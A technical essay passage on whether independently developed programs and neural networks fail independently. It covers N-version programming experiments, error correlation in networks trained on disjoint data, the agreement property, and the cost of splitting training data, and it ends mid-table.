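Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

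Avizienis called the students' process casual and said that the experiment did not measure N-version programming as his group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) practised it. The failure rates don't support the first complaint. Knight and Leveson's programs failed considerably less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates, although at least one of the UCLA experiments may have used unusually hard tests. As for the use of students, one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. Knight and Leveson guess that professionals' errors might be less random than students', and so more often shared, but no experiment had tested this.

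The critics also claimed that their own experiment at UCLA had given a different result, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that independence is a property of failures, and that the UCLA experiment had not measured how often its programs failed together. Their reply is right, because different faults caused some of the joint failures in their own experiment.

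The objection that the task was small is stronger. Knight and Leveson's specification ran to six pages and the UCLA one to 64. They answered that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. But they had always limited their conclusion to this one application, and the error-masking argument gives a specific reason to expect weaker dependence in some other applications.

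The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and later work partly supports them. Bishop describes an experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell that had stricter rules for the teams and much more testing. No fault appeared in more than two of its 12 programs. Before the last round of tests, though, a majority vote of three programs was on average only about 13 times more reliable than a single program, so the stricter process produced fewer shared faults but did not increase the benefit of voting.

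Finally, Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to counting a vote as failed when most versions were wrong but gave different answers, since a vote produces a wrong answer only when wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on the application. If railway programs disagree, the signals can safely turn red, but a flight control system has to keep producing outputs.

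The objections concern how large the effect would be on other tasks and under stricter development processes, which one experiment could not settle. None of them undermines the finding that independence failed for these 27 programs.

### The same task in 1985 and 2002

NASA sponsored a larger test in 1985. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program that estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The group that analysed the results included Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

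*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing exposed 61 distinct faults in the 20 versions. Seven of them, fewer than 12%, occurred in more than one version, and the most widespread affected up to 14. Most of the seven were trivial and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. In later operation, two different faults in the module that detects broken sensors also caused many joint failures. Bishop suggests this happened because both faults tend to show when a sensor's status changes.

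In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same program in C, from a corrected specification. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed, and the other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two programs failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three programs fail.

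The table compares single programs with majority votes among three programs in each experiment, in failures per million inputs averaged over all programs or all possible trios. The first and last rows were recalculated from the published counts, and the NASA figures come from Knight and Leveson's reply.

| Experiment | Programs | One program fails | Majority of three fails | Gain | Gain if independent |
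|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 702 | 37 | 19 times | about 640 times |
| NASA | 20 | about 6,000 | about 200 | about 30 times | not available |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 1,391 | 3 | about 450 times | about 410 times |

The size of the NASA gain is uncertain. Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only 4 times, while Cai and colleagues give 80 to 330 times. The higher range looks too high because they pair it with a single-program failure rate of 6.9%, but the almost 100,000 failures they describe imply a rate below 1%. The gain also varied widely between trios. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the NASA trios masked every failure, but one in ten improved on a single program by 20% or less. A developer who builds only one trio may therefore gain much less than the average.

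Cai and colleagues claim a reliability gain of 900 to 20,000 times for their own programs. They use a statistical model to estimate that a pair is 90 to 2,000 times more reliable than one program, then multiply by about 10 because they calculate that a trio fails 11 times less often than a pair. They got the factor of 11 by dividing the same 57 joint failures by the number of possible trios instead of the number of possible pairs, but they overlooked that each failing pair belongs to 32 trios. With those trios counted, a trio fails about three times as often as a pair, and its gain over a single program is about 450 times. That is still as much as independent failures would have given, and the total of 57 joint failures is close to the 63 expected. This match is weak evidence of independence, because only four programs failed at all and one of them, program 34, took part in every joint failure.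 Its programmers had typed in some intermediate results by hand instead of computing them. One pair failed together three times as often as chance predicts, and another pair never failed together, though chance predicts that it would on 17 inputs.

Before acceptance, 13 of the 34 Hong Kong programs had the same error in the display module, although the display was among the simplest parts. Five kinds of shared fault had also appeared in the NASA programs. For example, 11 American teams and 4 Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. The two groups worked 17 years apart, in different languages and on different continents, so nobody could have passed the mistake on. But they had the same task and mostly the same specification.

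### What it takes to keep teams apart

Knight and Leveson told their students not to discuss the project with each other. Students emailed questions to the organisers, who sent the answer to everybody if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification. Each program had its own set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson did not restrict which reference books students used, on the grounds that two companies would also consult the same ones.

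Answering teams' questions can take more work than keeping the teams from talking to each other. Bishop reports that each NASA team asked an average of 150 questions, which would be about 3,000 for all 20 teams, and that the coordinator can become badly overloaded. In the Iowa experiment, which had a better specification, the average was 11. Teams also don't always apply the corrections they receive. An experiment at UCLA had two shared specification faults, one because some text was illegible and the other because a team did not act on a change it had received. Later rules required the coordinator to check that every team had made the change.

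Voting makes the teams' designs more alike. Two correct programs can reach slightly different numbers, or choose different but equally safe actions, such as which of two trains to stop. Designers therefore have to specify points where the programs compare intermediate results, and each point fixes part of the design. In the UCLA programs, a version that had failed could recover by copying its internal state from the others, so all of them had to use the same variables. Knight and Leveson thought the designs had become practically identical. A reactor protection system like Canada's CANDU doesn't need these comparisons, because two different computers trigger separate shutdown mechanisms without voting.

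The most obvious drawback is that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Students spent an average of about 48 hours each on the launch interceptor program, including 27 on debugging and testing. The money for extra versions could instead pay for more testing of a single program, and Knight and Leveson complained that almost no experiment had compared the two approaches.

Bishop gives a rough model in which each program has probability p of having no faults and, pessimistically, any two faulty programs fail together. A trio is safe if at least two programs are fault-free, which has probability p²(3−2p). At p = 0.5 the trio is exactly as risky as one program. At p = 0.9 it is about 3 times less risky, and at p = 0.99 about 30 times. Redundancy therefore helps most when each program is already good, and a project that halves the effort on each version to develop a second may lose more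 than it gains. Two channels do better if either can trigger the safe action, because the pair is unsafe only if both are faulty, which has probability (1−p)².

No one knows how much each precaution helps. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for British nuclear operators, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain that there are too many combinations of practices to test, and that an effect measured in one project might not carry over to the next. They consider simply separating the development efforts the most important step, because human errors are partly random. After that, they recommend any cheap measure with no obvious harm, and they share the general view that differences in early, high-level decisions matter more than differences in programming language.

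### Versions written by language models

Language models have removed most of the cost of writing an additional version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, using their specification and a million random inputs. It obtained 69 programs from 23 models writing in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance tests and 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

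Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side. The published counts fit a simple model in which about 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Under that model, a new program from this population would have roughly a 37% chance of failing on each of those inputs. Using different programming languages did not help much. Among the pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

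A majority vote among three of the agents' programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of about 3. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 1,000. For the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, it was 19. The agents' programs failed less often than the students' on average, but their mistakes were more alike.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from voting is lost on a wider set of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. For each group of three or five programs, the researchers calculated how often a majority would pass every test if failures were independent. Voting could have added at most the difference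 between that figure and the average reliability of the individual programs. Actual voting achieved 43% of this possible gain with three programs and 44% with five, raising average reliability from 0.88 to only 0.90 and 0.91 respectively.

Programs from a single model did worse, at 27% and 24%, so using different models was the most effective form of separation in this study. Changing the prompt made little difference. The figures probably do not distinguish shared mistakes from the effect of hard tests, because the calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard. They also come from small or older models, not the largest systems of 2026.

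The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97 under voting, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A weaker model can outvote a stronger one under majority voting. Under the OR rule for pedestrians, a weaker model can add false alarms but no misses.

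## How far do errors overlap when networks are trained on disjoint data?

Knight and Leveson had programmers work separately, then counted how often their programs failed on the same inputs. The equivalent experiment with neural networks takes far fewer resources. A researcher divides a pool of labelled images in two, trains one network on each half, and tests both on images from neither half. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with small image classifiers, and other researchers have measured how often networks trained this way agree. All of these studies split a single pool at random, which is the weakest form of separation.

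### Two small networks on letters and photographs

Gottschalk and colleagues used two standard collections of small images. They took the 26 classes of letters from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and used 60,000 images for training, 20,000 for validation (checking progress during training) and the remaining 65,600 for testing. They also used CIFAR-10's standard 50,000 training photographs, keeping a quarter for validation, and its 10,000 test photographs. The basic network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, and a final layer that chooses the class.

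Gottschalk and colleagues varied three things across pairs of networks. The two networks in a pair had either the same training images or disjoint halves of them. They had either the same architecture or different ones, one with a third convolutional layer. Their random starting weights came from either the same distribution or two slightly different ones. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

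Only the training data noticeably changed the error correlation ρ. On EMNIST, ρ was 0.71 in all four combinations with shared data and 0.57 or 0.58 in all four with disjoint data. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.73 or 0.74 with shared data and 0.65 or 0.66 with disjoint data. Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved ρ by at most about 0.01. This is weak evidence about design in general, because the architectures differed by only one layer, which is a small change compared with the difference between two families of object detector. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected under independence, rejected independence for every combination on both datasets.

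The networks trained on disjoint data were also less accurate. A lower ρ reduces the joint failure rate and a higher error rate raises it, so a developer needs both numbers to judge whether the pair improved. The table covers the pairs with the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights. Gottschalk and colleagues published the accuracies and ρ, and the last three columns follow from the formula for joint failures.

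| Training data | One network wrong | ρ | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Share of one network's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, shared | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% | 74% |
| EMNIST, disjoint | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 1.1% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, shared | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% | 7.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, disjoint | 33.9% | 0.66 | 26.3% | 11.5% | 78% |

On EMNIST, splitting the training data made each network fail on an extra 1.5% of images, but the other network was right on nearly all of those, so the joint failure rate barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the split raised each network's error rate by about 6 points, and about 4 of those points were joint failures. Also giving the networks different architectures and starting weights hardly changed the joint failure rates, which were about 6.5% on EMNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10.

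The CIFAR-10 difference is far larger than the variation between runs. The EMNIST figures are too close to tell apart, because changing ρ by 0.01 moves the joint rate by about 0.1 points.

### How many images did each network have?

What the table means depends on how many images each network trained on, which the paper leaves unclear. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained all networks with only half of the training data to keep them comparable, because pairs with the same data would otherwise have had twice as much. This sentence appears in both the preprint and the published chapter. Taken literally, it means that every network trained on 30,000 letters or 18,750 photographs, whether or not its partner had the same ones.

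In that case the networks in both kinds of pair should have been equally accurate, apart from chance. But the disjoint networks were 1.5 points less accurate on EMNIST and 6.2 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Across ten runs of the same combination, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.14 points on EMNIST and 0.74 on CIFAR-10, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Perhaps the shared pairs trained on the full set after all, or perhaps all pairs drew on half of the data and the disjoint pairs split that half, leaving each of their networks with a quarter. Either way, a disjoint network had half as many images as a shared one. A later experiment in the same paper gives some support to the first possibility, because single networks on EMNIST reached 91% to 92%, about the same as the networks in the shared pairs. However, the paper doesn't give the number of training images there either.

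If the disjoint networks had half as many images, the table shows the choice facing developers with a fixed pool of images, and splitting the pool was not worthwhile on these two tasks. As described earlier, splitting removes the variance that a shared dataset causes but makes every input harder. If the sentence is literally true, something other than the amount of data lowered the accuracy, and the table mixes that factor's effect with the effect of separate data.

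Separate data might reduce joint failures for a developer with enough of it to give each network as many images as the shared pair had, with no overlap. If the networks then kept the shared pair's accuracy and ρ had the disjoint pair's value, the joint failure rate would be 5.4% instead of 6.5% on EMNIST, and 20.9% instead of 22.3% on CIFAR-10, reductions of about a sixth and a sixteenth. This rough calculation assumes that ρ doesn't change as the training sets grow, which the experiment did not test.

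### Errors made with confidence

Gottschalk and colleagues also asked whether the failures become independent among images of similar difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts if the images in a group are all equally hard. They used the networks' uncertainty to measure difficulty. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the entropy of these probabilities is low if nearly all of the probability is on one class and high if it is spread over many. The researchers added the two networks' entropies for each test image, sorted the images by the total, and split them into eight equal groups, from group 1, where the networks were most confident, to group 8, where they were least confident. On EMNIST each group has about 8,200 images.

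| Group | ρ, EMNIST, shared data | ρ, EMNIST, disjoint data | ρ, CIFAR-10, shared data | ρ, CIFAR-10, disjoint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8 (least confident) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

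The correlation is highest where the networks are most confident. In the first groups, if one network is wrong, the other is almost always wrong too, even if they share no training images. The tests rejected independence even in group 8, where ρ is lowest.

This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee. Any correlation left within a group comes from differences in difficulty within that group, so entropy is a poor measure of difficulty. Most images in group 1 are easy for practically every network. The few errors there probably come from images that practically every network gets wrong, such as a handwritten "l" that looks like an "i", or a photograph with a wrong label in the test set. A group that mixes images with θ near 0 and a few with θ near 1 will have a correlation near 1.

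The confident groups probably contain few errors, but Gottschalk and colleagues report only correlations for the groups, so it is hard to say how much each adds to the joint failure rate. For a car these errors would be the most awkward kind. A designer can make the car slow down if either network is unsure or if the two disagree, and neither rule helps when both are confidently wrong in the same way. Disjoint data did little about these errors. Most of the drop in ρ on EMNIST is in groups 6 to 8, where the networks were already unsure. (The comparison is approximate, because each pair sorts the images by its own entropy, so a given group doesn't contain the same images in each column.)

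### Training networks to fail differently

If separate data do not make the errors independent, a developer could try to train the networks to err independently. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the training of two EMNIST networks that used the same images. When either network misclassifies a training image, the penalty grows with the probability that the other assigns to the same wrong answer. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

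As λ rose from 0 to 200, ρ fell from about 0.7 to below 0.3, and the average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. For redundancy, the loss of accuracy outweighed the lower correlation. Two networks that are each wrong on 28% of images would both be wrong on 7.8% of images even if ρ were zero, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary pair. A mild penalty worked better. At λ = 7.5, ρ was around 0.5, and the combined accuracy of the two networks (adding their probabilities and choosing the class with the highest sum) was almost one percentage point above the 93.5% reached without the penalty.

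The pattern was similar with five networks. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained each network separately in the ordinary way, the average correlation between their errors was 0.67. At least one of the five was right on 96% of test images, so all five were wrong on about 4%. Each network alone was right on about 91%, so if their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 1 image in 170,000. A penalty with λ = 10 raised the share of images that at least one network got right from 96% to 97%, but lowered the share that all five got right from 85% to 76%.

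At λ = 100 the five networks had accuracies of 73%, 91%, 60%, 51% and 39%, so the penalty had in effect sacrificed the accuracy of some of them. These results also show how ρ can be misleading when networks differ in accuracy. The correlation between the errors of the best and worst networks was only 0.18, the lowest of any pair. But with the published accuracies, the formula for unequal error rates gives a joint failure rate of about 8%, while the best network alone fails on 9%. The worst network therefore also fails on roughly nine in ten of the inputs that the best one gets wrong.

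Gottschalk and colleagues tried another penalty that acted directly on the correlation. It made the correlation negative, but it improved the group of networks even less.

Giving the networks different inputs reduced the overlap in errors more than a penalty did. Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits, and gave each of five networks flat pictures of the same digits from a different angle to imitate five sensors. The average error correlation was about 0.24, much lower than the 0.58 that disjoint data gave on EMNIST, though the comparison is loose because the task, network accuracies and dataset size all differ. Each network was right on only 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. With independent errors, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of the digits instead of 3%. The five views are only a rough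 stand-in for real sensors, since cameras and radars differ from each other far more than two views of one digit do.

### Networks agree with each other as often as they are right

Gottschalk and colleagues measured joint errors directly, while Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, used a simpler measure, how often two networks give the same answer. Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of classifiers with the same design and training method on random disjoint subsets of a training set, each with the same number of examples. They compared each classifier's test accuracy with the share of test images on which the pair agreed.

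Two classifiers trained on disjoint data agreed with each other nearly as often as each was right. If each was right on 70% of test images, they agreed on about 70%. This held for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, for training sets of different sizes. It also held roughly for kernel methods (older classifiers that compare new inputs with the training examples) and for decision trees on 92 small tabular tasks. Nakkiran and Bansal call this the agreement property and state it as a conjecture, because they do not know exactly which classifiers and datasets it covers.

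Networks with an error rate of ε disagree with each other at a rate close to ε. This is surprising because the rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 2ε. It would be well below ε if the networks made mostly the same errors, and above ε if their errors were unrelated.

For redundancy the property has an unwelcome consequence. Take 1,000 test images and two networks that are each wrong on 100 of them, so that between them they give 200 wrong answers. By the agreement property, they disagree on 100 images. Whenever exactly one network is wrong, the networks disagree, so this can happen on at most 100 images, which account for at most 100 of the wrong answers. At least 100 wrong answers remain, and they can only come from images on which both networks are wrong. Each of those images uses up two wrong answers, so there are at least 50 of them. In general, with disagreement rate D,

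joint failure rate ≥ ε − D/2

and if D = ε, the joint failure rate is at least ε/2. However small ε is, the second network then removes at most half of the first one's errors. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the pair misses at least 1 in 2,000.

With only two possible answers, the joint failure rate is exactly ε/2, as in the earlier calibration theorem. With more classes, the networks can be wrong in different ways, and the joint failure rate can be higher. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks, trained on disjoint data, are above the bound, with 62% of errors repeated on EMNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10.

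The same counting applies to systems that compare the two networks' outputs instead of braking when either network reports something. If the agreement property holds exactly, the rate at which both networks fail and the rate at which both give the same wrong answer add up to ε. In the example with 1,000 images, if both networks fail on 80, they give the same wrong answer on 20 and different wrong answers on 60. Comparing the outputs detects the 60 but not the 20. The undetected errors are at most half of one network's errors, and exactly half on a yes-or-no question.

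The agreement property also implies that some images cause failures in at least half of all the networks that the training process could produce. The joint failure rate is at most ε times the highest difficulty, θmax, so a joint rate of at least ε/2 requires a θmax of at least one half. The remaining errors therefore can't all be rare accidents of one particular training run.

### Explanations and their limits

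Nakkiran and Bansal tested and rejected a simple explanation, in which every network gets the easy images right and guesses at random among the classes on the hard ones. On a hard image, a network would then be as likely to match another network as to match the true label, so agreement would equal accuracy overall. The measurements did not show such a clean division between easy and hard images. They also did not support the weaker idea that accuracy and agreement match on each image separately. Networks disagree more often than they are wrong on some images and are wrong more often than they disagree on others, and these differences balance out.

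Jiang and colleagues explained the balance by calibration, the condition behind their theorem. The proof for a yes-or-no task is short.

1. Take all the images on which a share q of the networks that a process could produce answer "pedestrian".
2. Pick two of those networks at random. One answers "pedestrian" and the other does not with probability 2q(1−q), so this is their disagreement rate on the group.
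3. Calibration means that a share q of the images in the group really contain a pedestrian. A network misses one on a share q(1−q) of the group and reports a phantom on a share (1−q)q. Its error rate is again 2q(1−q).
4. Disagreement and error are equal in every such group, so they are equal overall.

On a calibrated group of images, the true label behaves like the answer of one more network. The argument holds for any source of randomness, whether the networks have disjoint training data or differ only in their seed, provided that they are calibrated as a population. Jiang and colleagues did not prove that training produces calibration.

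They also compared sources of randomness in their experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks that differed only in the order of their training images disagreed on 30.2% of test images, and two that differed only in which images they were trained on disagreed on 35.4%. The error rates were almost the same.

In the experiments on three image benchmarks, the error rate was typically between 0.9 and 1.0 times the disagreement rate for networks with disjoint data, and between 1.0 and 1.3 times for networks with shared data. The bound implies that the share of errors that both networks make is at least about 44% to 50% for disjoint data, and at least 50% to 62% for shared data. The actual shares may be higher, but the difference between the two ranges is small.

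Redundancy can help less when each channel is a vote among many networks. Nakkiran and Bansal note that such votes behave differently from single networks and come closer to the best possible classifier. Suppose channels A and B are majority votes of different networks from the same process. On a yes-or-no question, a large vote is wrong on the images that more than half of the networks from that process get wrong. Each channel may be more accurate than a single network, but as the votes include more networks, the two channels' errors become identical and the second channel adds nothing.

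Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, repeated and criticised Jiang and colleagues' work, showing that the theorem is nearly a restatement of its own assumption. The disagreement rate, averaged over the networks, is the population's predicted error, and calibration on all classes means that predicted and actual error match. The theorem therefore holds for any probabilistic classifier, not only for networks with different seeds.

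Kirsch and Gal's practical objection is more important here. They found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, even on images like those in the training set, so it is least reliable on the images where the networks have most trouble. Checking calibration on a new kind of image also requires labels for those images, so a developer cannot use disagreement to avoid labelling. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about this to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the criticism.

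Nakkiran and Bansal had warned that the agreement property weakens on inputs unlike the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested this with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks that started from a pretrained model, error and disagreement stayed close in most combinations of training and test images. The two diverged when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

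This matters because the half-rate bound depends on D = ε. The general inequality, joint failure rate ≥ ε − D/2, follows from counting alone and always holds when the networks have equal error rates. In a new city, the networks share more than half of their errors if they are wrong more often than they disagree, but the guaranteed share drops below half if they disagree more often than they are wrong. Low disagreement alone is not evidence of safety, because two networks that disagree on 1% of images might each be wrong on 0.5% and never together, or each be wrong on 10% and almost always together.

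The property also may not apply to driving networks. Nakkiran and Bansal state their conjecture for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and they do not expect it to hold in the same form if training stops earlier. A network trained on a very large and noisy fleet dataset may never fit its data perfectly.

### Inputs designed to cause errors

Ordinary test images show how often networks fail together by accident, but an attacker can look for images that make a network fail, usually by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that many images made to mislead one network also misled another trained on a different part of the dataset. Later work has repeatedly found this transfer between networks of different designs, although it is usually less reliable when the attacker wants the second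 network to give a particular wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that transfer happens because images contain patterns that people do not notice but that do help to predict the label. In their account, networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data learn similar patterns and are therefore vulnerable to similar changes. An error correlation from ordinary test images therefore does not describe how two channels behave under attack, and separate training data alone are a weak defence.

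### Small networks and high error rates

None of these correlation and agreement experiments used an object detector or a driving dataset. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their networks had two or three convolutional layers and were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, which would be unacceptable in a pedestrian detector. Few studies appear to have directly measured how disjoint training data affect the joint errors of modern detection or driving networks.

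Newer work on correlated errors tends to address a slightly different question. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several kinds of model, including linear regression and two neural networks, on data about Californian house prices. All the correlations between the models' errors were positive, and the errors of the two neural networks were significantly correlated with each other and with those of the linear regression. Error here means the gap between a predicted and an actual price, so the correlation coefficient is not the ρ of two failure events. The paper mainly compares kinds of model, so it provides little information about the effect of separate data.

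The results for small classifiers give one reason to doubt that better networks will have independent errors. With shared data, ρ was about 0.59 for Doran and Reif's digit classifiers, which were wrong on 0.4% of images. It was about 0.6 for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, wrong on 5.6%, and 0.71 and 0.73 for the networks of Gottschalk and colleagues, wrong on 9% and 28%. Across these experiments, the error rate varies by a factor of about 70 and ρ by much less. If the errors were independent, ρ would fall about as fast as the error rate. The tasks differ, so this is only a hint. If disjoint data gave two pedestrian detectors the EMNIST value of 0.58, and each missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss about 1 in 1,700.

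## What does the split cost each network?

Two networks that divide a pool of images each learn from fewer images than if both trained on the whole pool. In the experiments of Gottschalk and colleagues, the resulting loss of accuracy cancelled the benefit of less correlated errors on letters and outweighed it on photographs. How much accuracy a network loses depends on its learning curve, the relation between the number of training examples and the network's error. A developer can measure the curve before paying for a second channel, by training one network design on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data.

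### Measured learning curves

*A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) describes the power law as the standard model of learning curves:

error = c·n^(−β)

Here n is the number of training examples, c is a constant that depends on the task, and the exponent β sets how quickly the error falls as n grows. Dividing the data among k networks multiplies each network's error by k^β. With β = 0.3, a two-way split raises the error by 23% and a three-way split raises it by 39%. A network that missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 when trained on all the data would miss about 1 in 810 after a two-way split and about 1 in 720 after a three-way split.

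Exponents for image recognition vary a lot. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) cites 0.35 for ResNets on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its own experiment on plant pictures gave 0.62. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports values of 0.3 and 0.7 from another study. It describes the power law as only a good candidate, because the studies behind it rarely tested it against other formulas. Measured exponents for object detection seem to be rare. The review mentions a study of a large internal Google dataset in which mean average precision, a common score for detectors, rose with the logarithm of the dataset size. On such a curve, halving the data lowers the score by the same number of points at any dataset size.

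Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to turn camera images directly into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. Their main measure of error was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead. The best overall fit to the learning curve was a power law plus a floor, an error that more data cannot remove. The exponent was about 0.4, but the floor was 54% of the error at 16 hours, so the curve flattened early. Halving the largest dataset, from 8,192 to 4,096 hours, raised the error only from 0.912 to 0.936 metres, or 2.6%. On the fitted curve, halving 32 hours raises the error by 12%.

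The flattening was partly due to the size of the network. A larger version, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one trained on 8,192 hours. A team with half of the dataset could therefore use the larger network and still beat the smaller one trained on all of it. But the larger network gains more from extra data, so a split would hurt it more.

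Naumann and colleagues also let their networks drive in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The distance the car covered before leaving the road reached about 1 km with 256 hours of training data and did not improve with more. By that measure, splitting 1,000 hours would not make the networks drive worse. The plateau may be specific to their method, because *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report based on about 500,000 hours of driving, found that results with the network in control kept improving with scale.

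The theoretical paper *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) connects the exponent to how unevenly situations occur. If all K kinds of situation are equally common, the share of situations that a learner has not mastered after n examples is e^(−n/K), which soon becomes tiny. If the k-th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), the unmastered share follows a power law with exponent s/(1+s), which is 0.3 for s = 0.43. The error falls slowly in this case because the training data always miss some rare kinds of situation.

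### The break-even rule

When failures are rare and strongly correlated, the joint failure rate is roughly ρp, because p² is tiny. Suppose two networks that share a whole pool each fail at rate p, with error correlation ρ₁. If they split the pool, each fails at rate 2^β·p, and the correlation changes to ρ₂:

shared pool: joint failure rate ≈ ρ₁·p

split pool: joint failure rate ≈ ρ₂·2^β·p

The split reduces joint failures only if ρ₂ is less than 2^(−β) times ρ₁. With β = 0.3, that factor is 0.81, so the correlation has to fall by more than 19%.

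| Exponent β | Error of each network, data halved | Error of each network, data split three ways | Fall in ρ needed for halving to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +15% | +25% | 13% |
| 0.3 | +23% | +39% | 19% |
| 0.35 | +27% | +47% | 22% |
| 0.4 | +32% | +55% | 24% |
| 0.62 | +54% | +98% | 35% |

For Gottschalk and colleagues' networks, ρ fell by about 18% on letters and 10% on photographs. The networks err too often for the approximation to be exact, but the rule gives roughly the right result, a draw on letters and a loss on photographs.

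The disagreement rates Jiang and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. As calculated earlier, splitting their 10,000 photographs would help only if it made the images less than about 6% harder, which corresponds to an exponent below 0.09. All the image-recognition exponents above are several times larger. For the driving networks at 8,192 hours, however, a 2.6% loss corresponds to a local exponent of about 0.04. Splitting a very large dataset can therefore do little harm, at least for a network too small to make full use of it. But errors at the floor may be ones that any network of that kind makes, in which case separate data would not make them less correlated.

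In the theoretical model, splitting the data leaves the joint failure rate exactly the same. The model's learner masters a kind of situation after one example, so it fails only on kinds missing from its data, as in the earlier case of a pool without wheelchair users. A split multiplies each network's failure rate by 2^β, but it also divides the share of its errors that the other network repeats by 2^β.

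The rule covers only misses. If the car brakes when either network reports a pedestrian, the split also affects false alarms. Suppose each network raises 1 false alarm per 10,000 images and 70% of them coincide with the other's. The car then brakes needlessly in 1.3 of every 10,000 images. Now suppose a split breaks even at β = 0.3 and false alarms change in the same way as misses. Each network then raises 1.23 false alarms per 10,000 images, 57% of which coincide, and the car brakes needlessly in 1.76 of every 10,000 images. Needless braking is 36% more frequent, although the joint miss rate is unchanged.

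### Experiments with parts of a dataset

Privacy researchers have also divided training data. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) describe PATE, a method that divides sensitive data into disjoint parts, trains a "teacher" network on each and lets the teachers vote on new inputs. Random noise in the vote count hides the influence of any one person's data. The experiments used 250 teachers for each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

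SISA training, introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), divides data so that a company can delete someone's records with less computation. Each network trains on its own part, or shard, and the networks vote. To delete a record, the company retrains only the network whose shard contained it.

| Task | One network, all data | Average network, one part | Vote of all networks |
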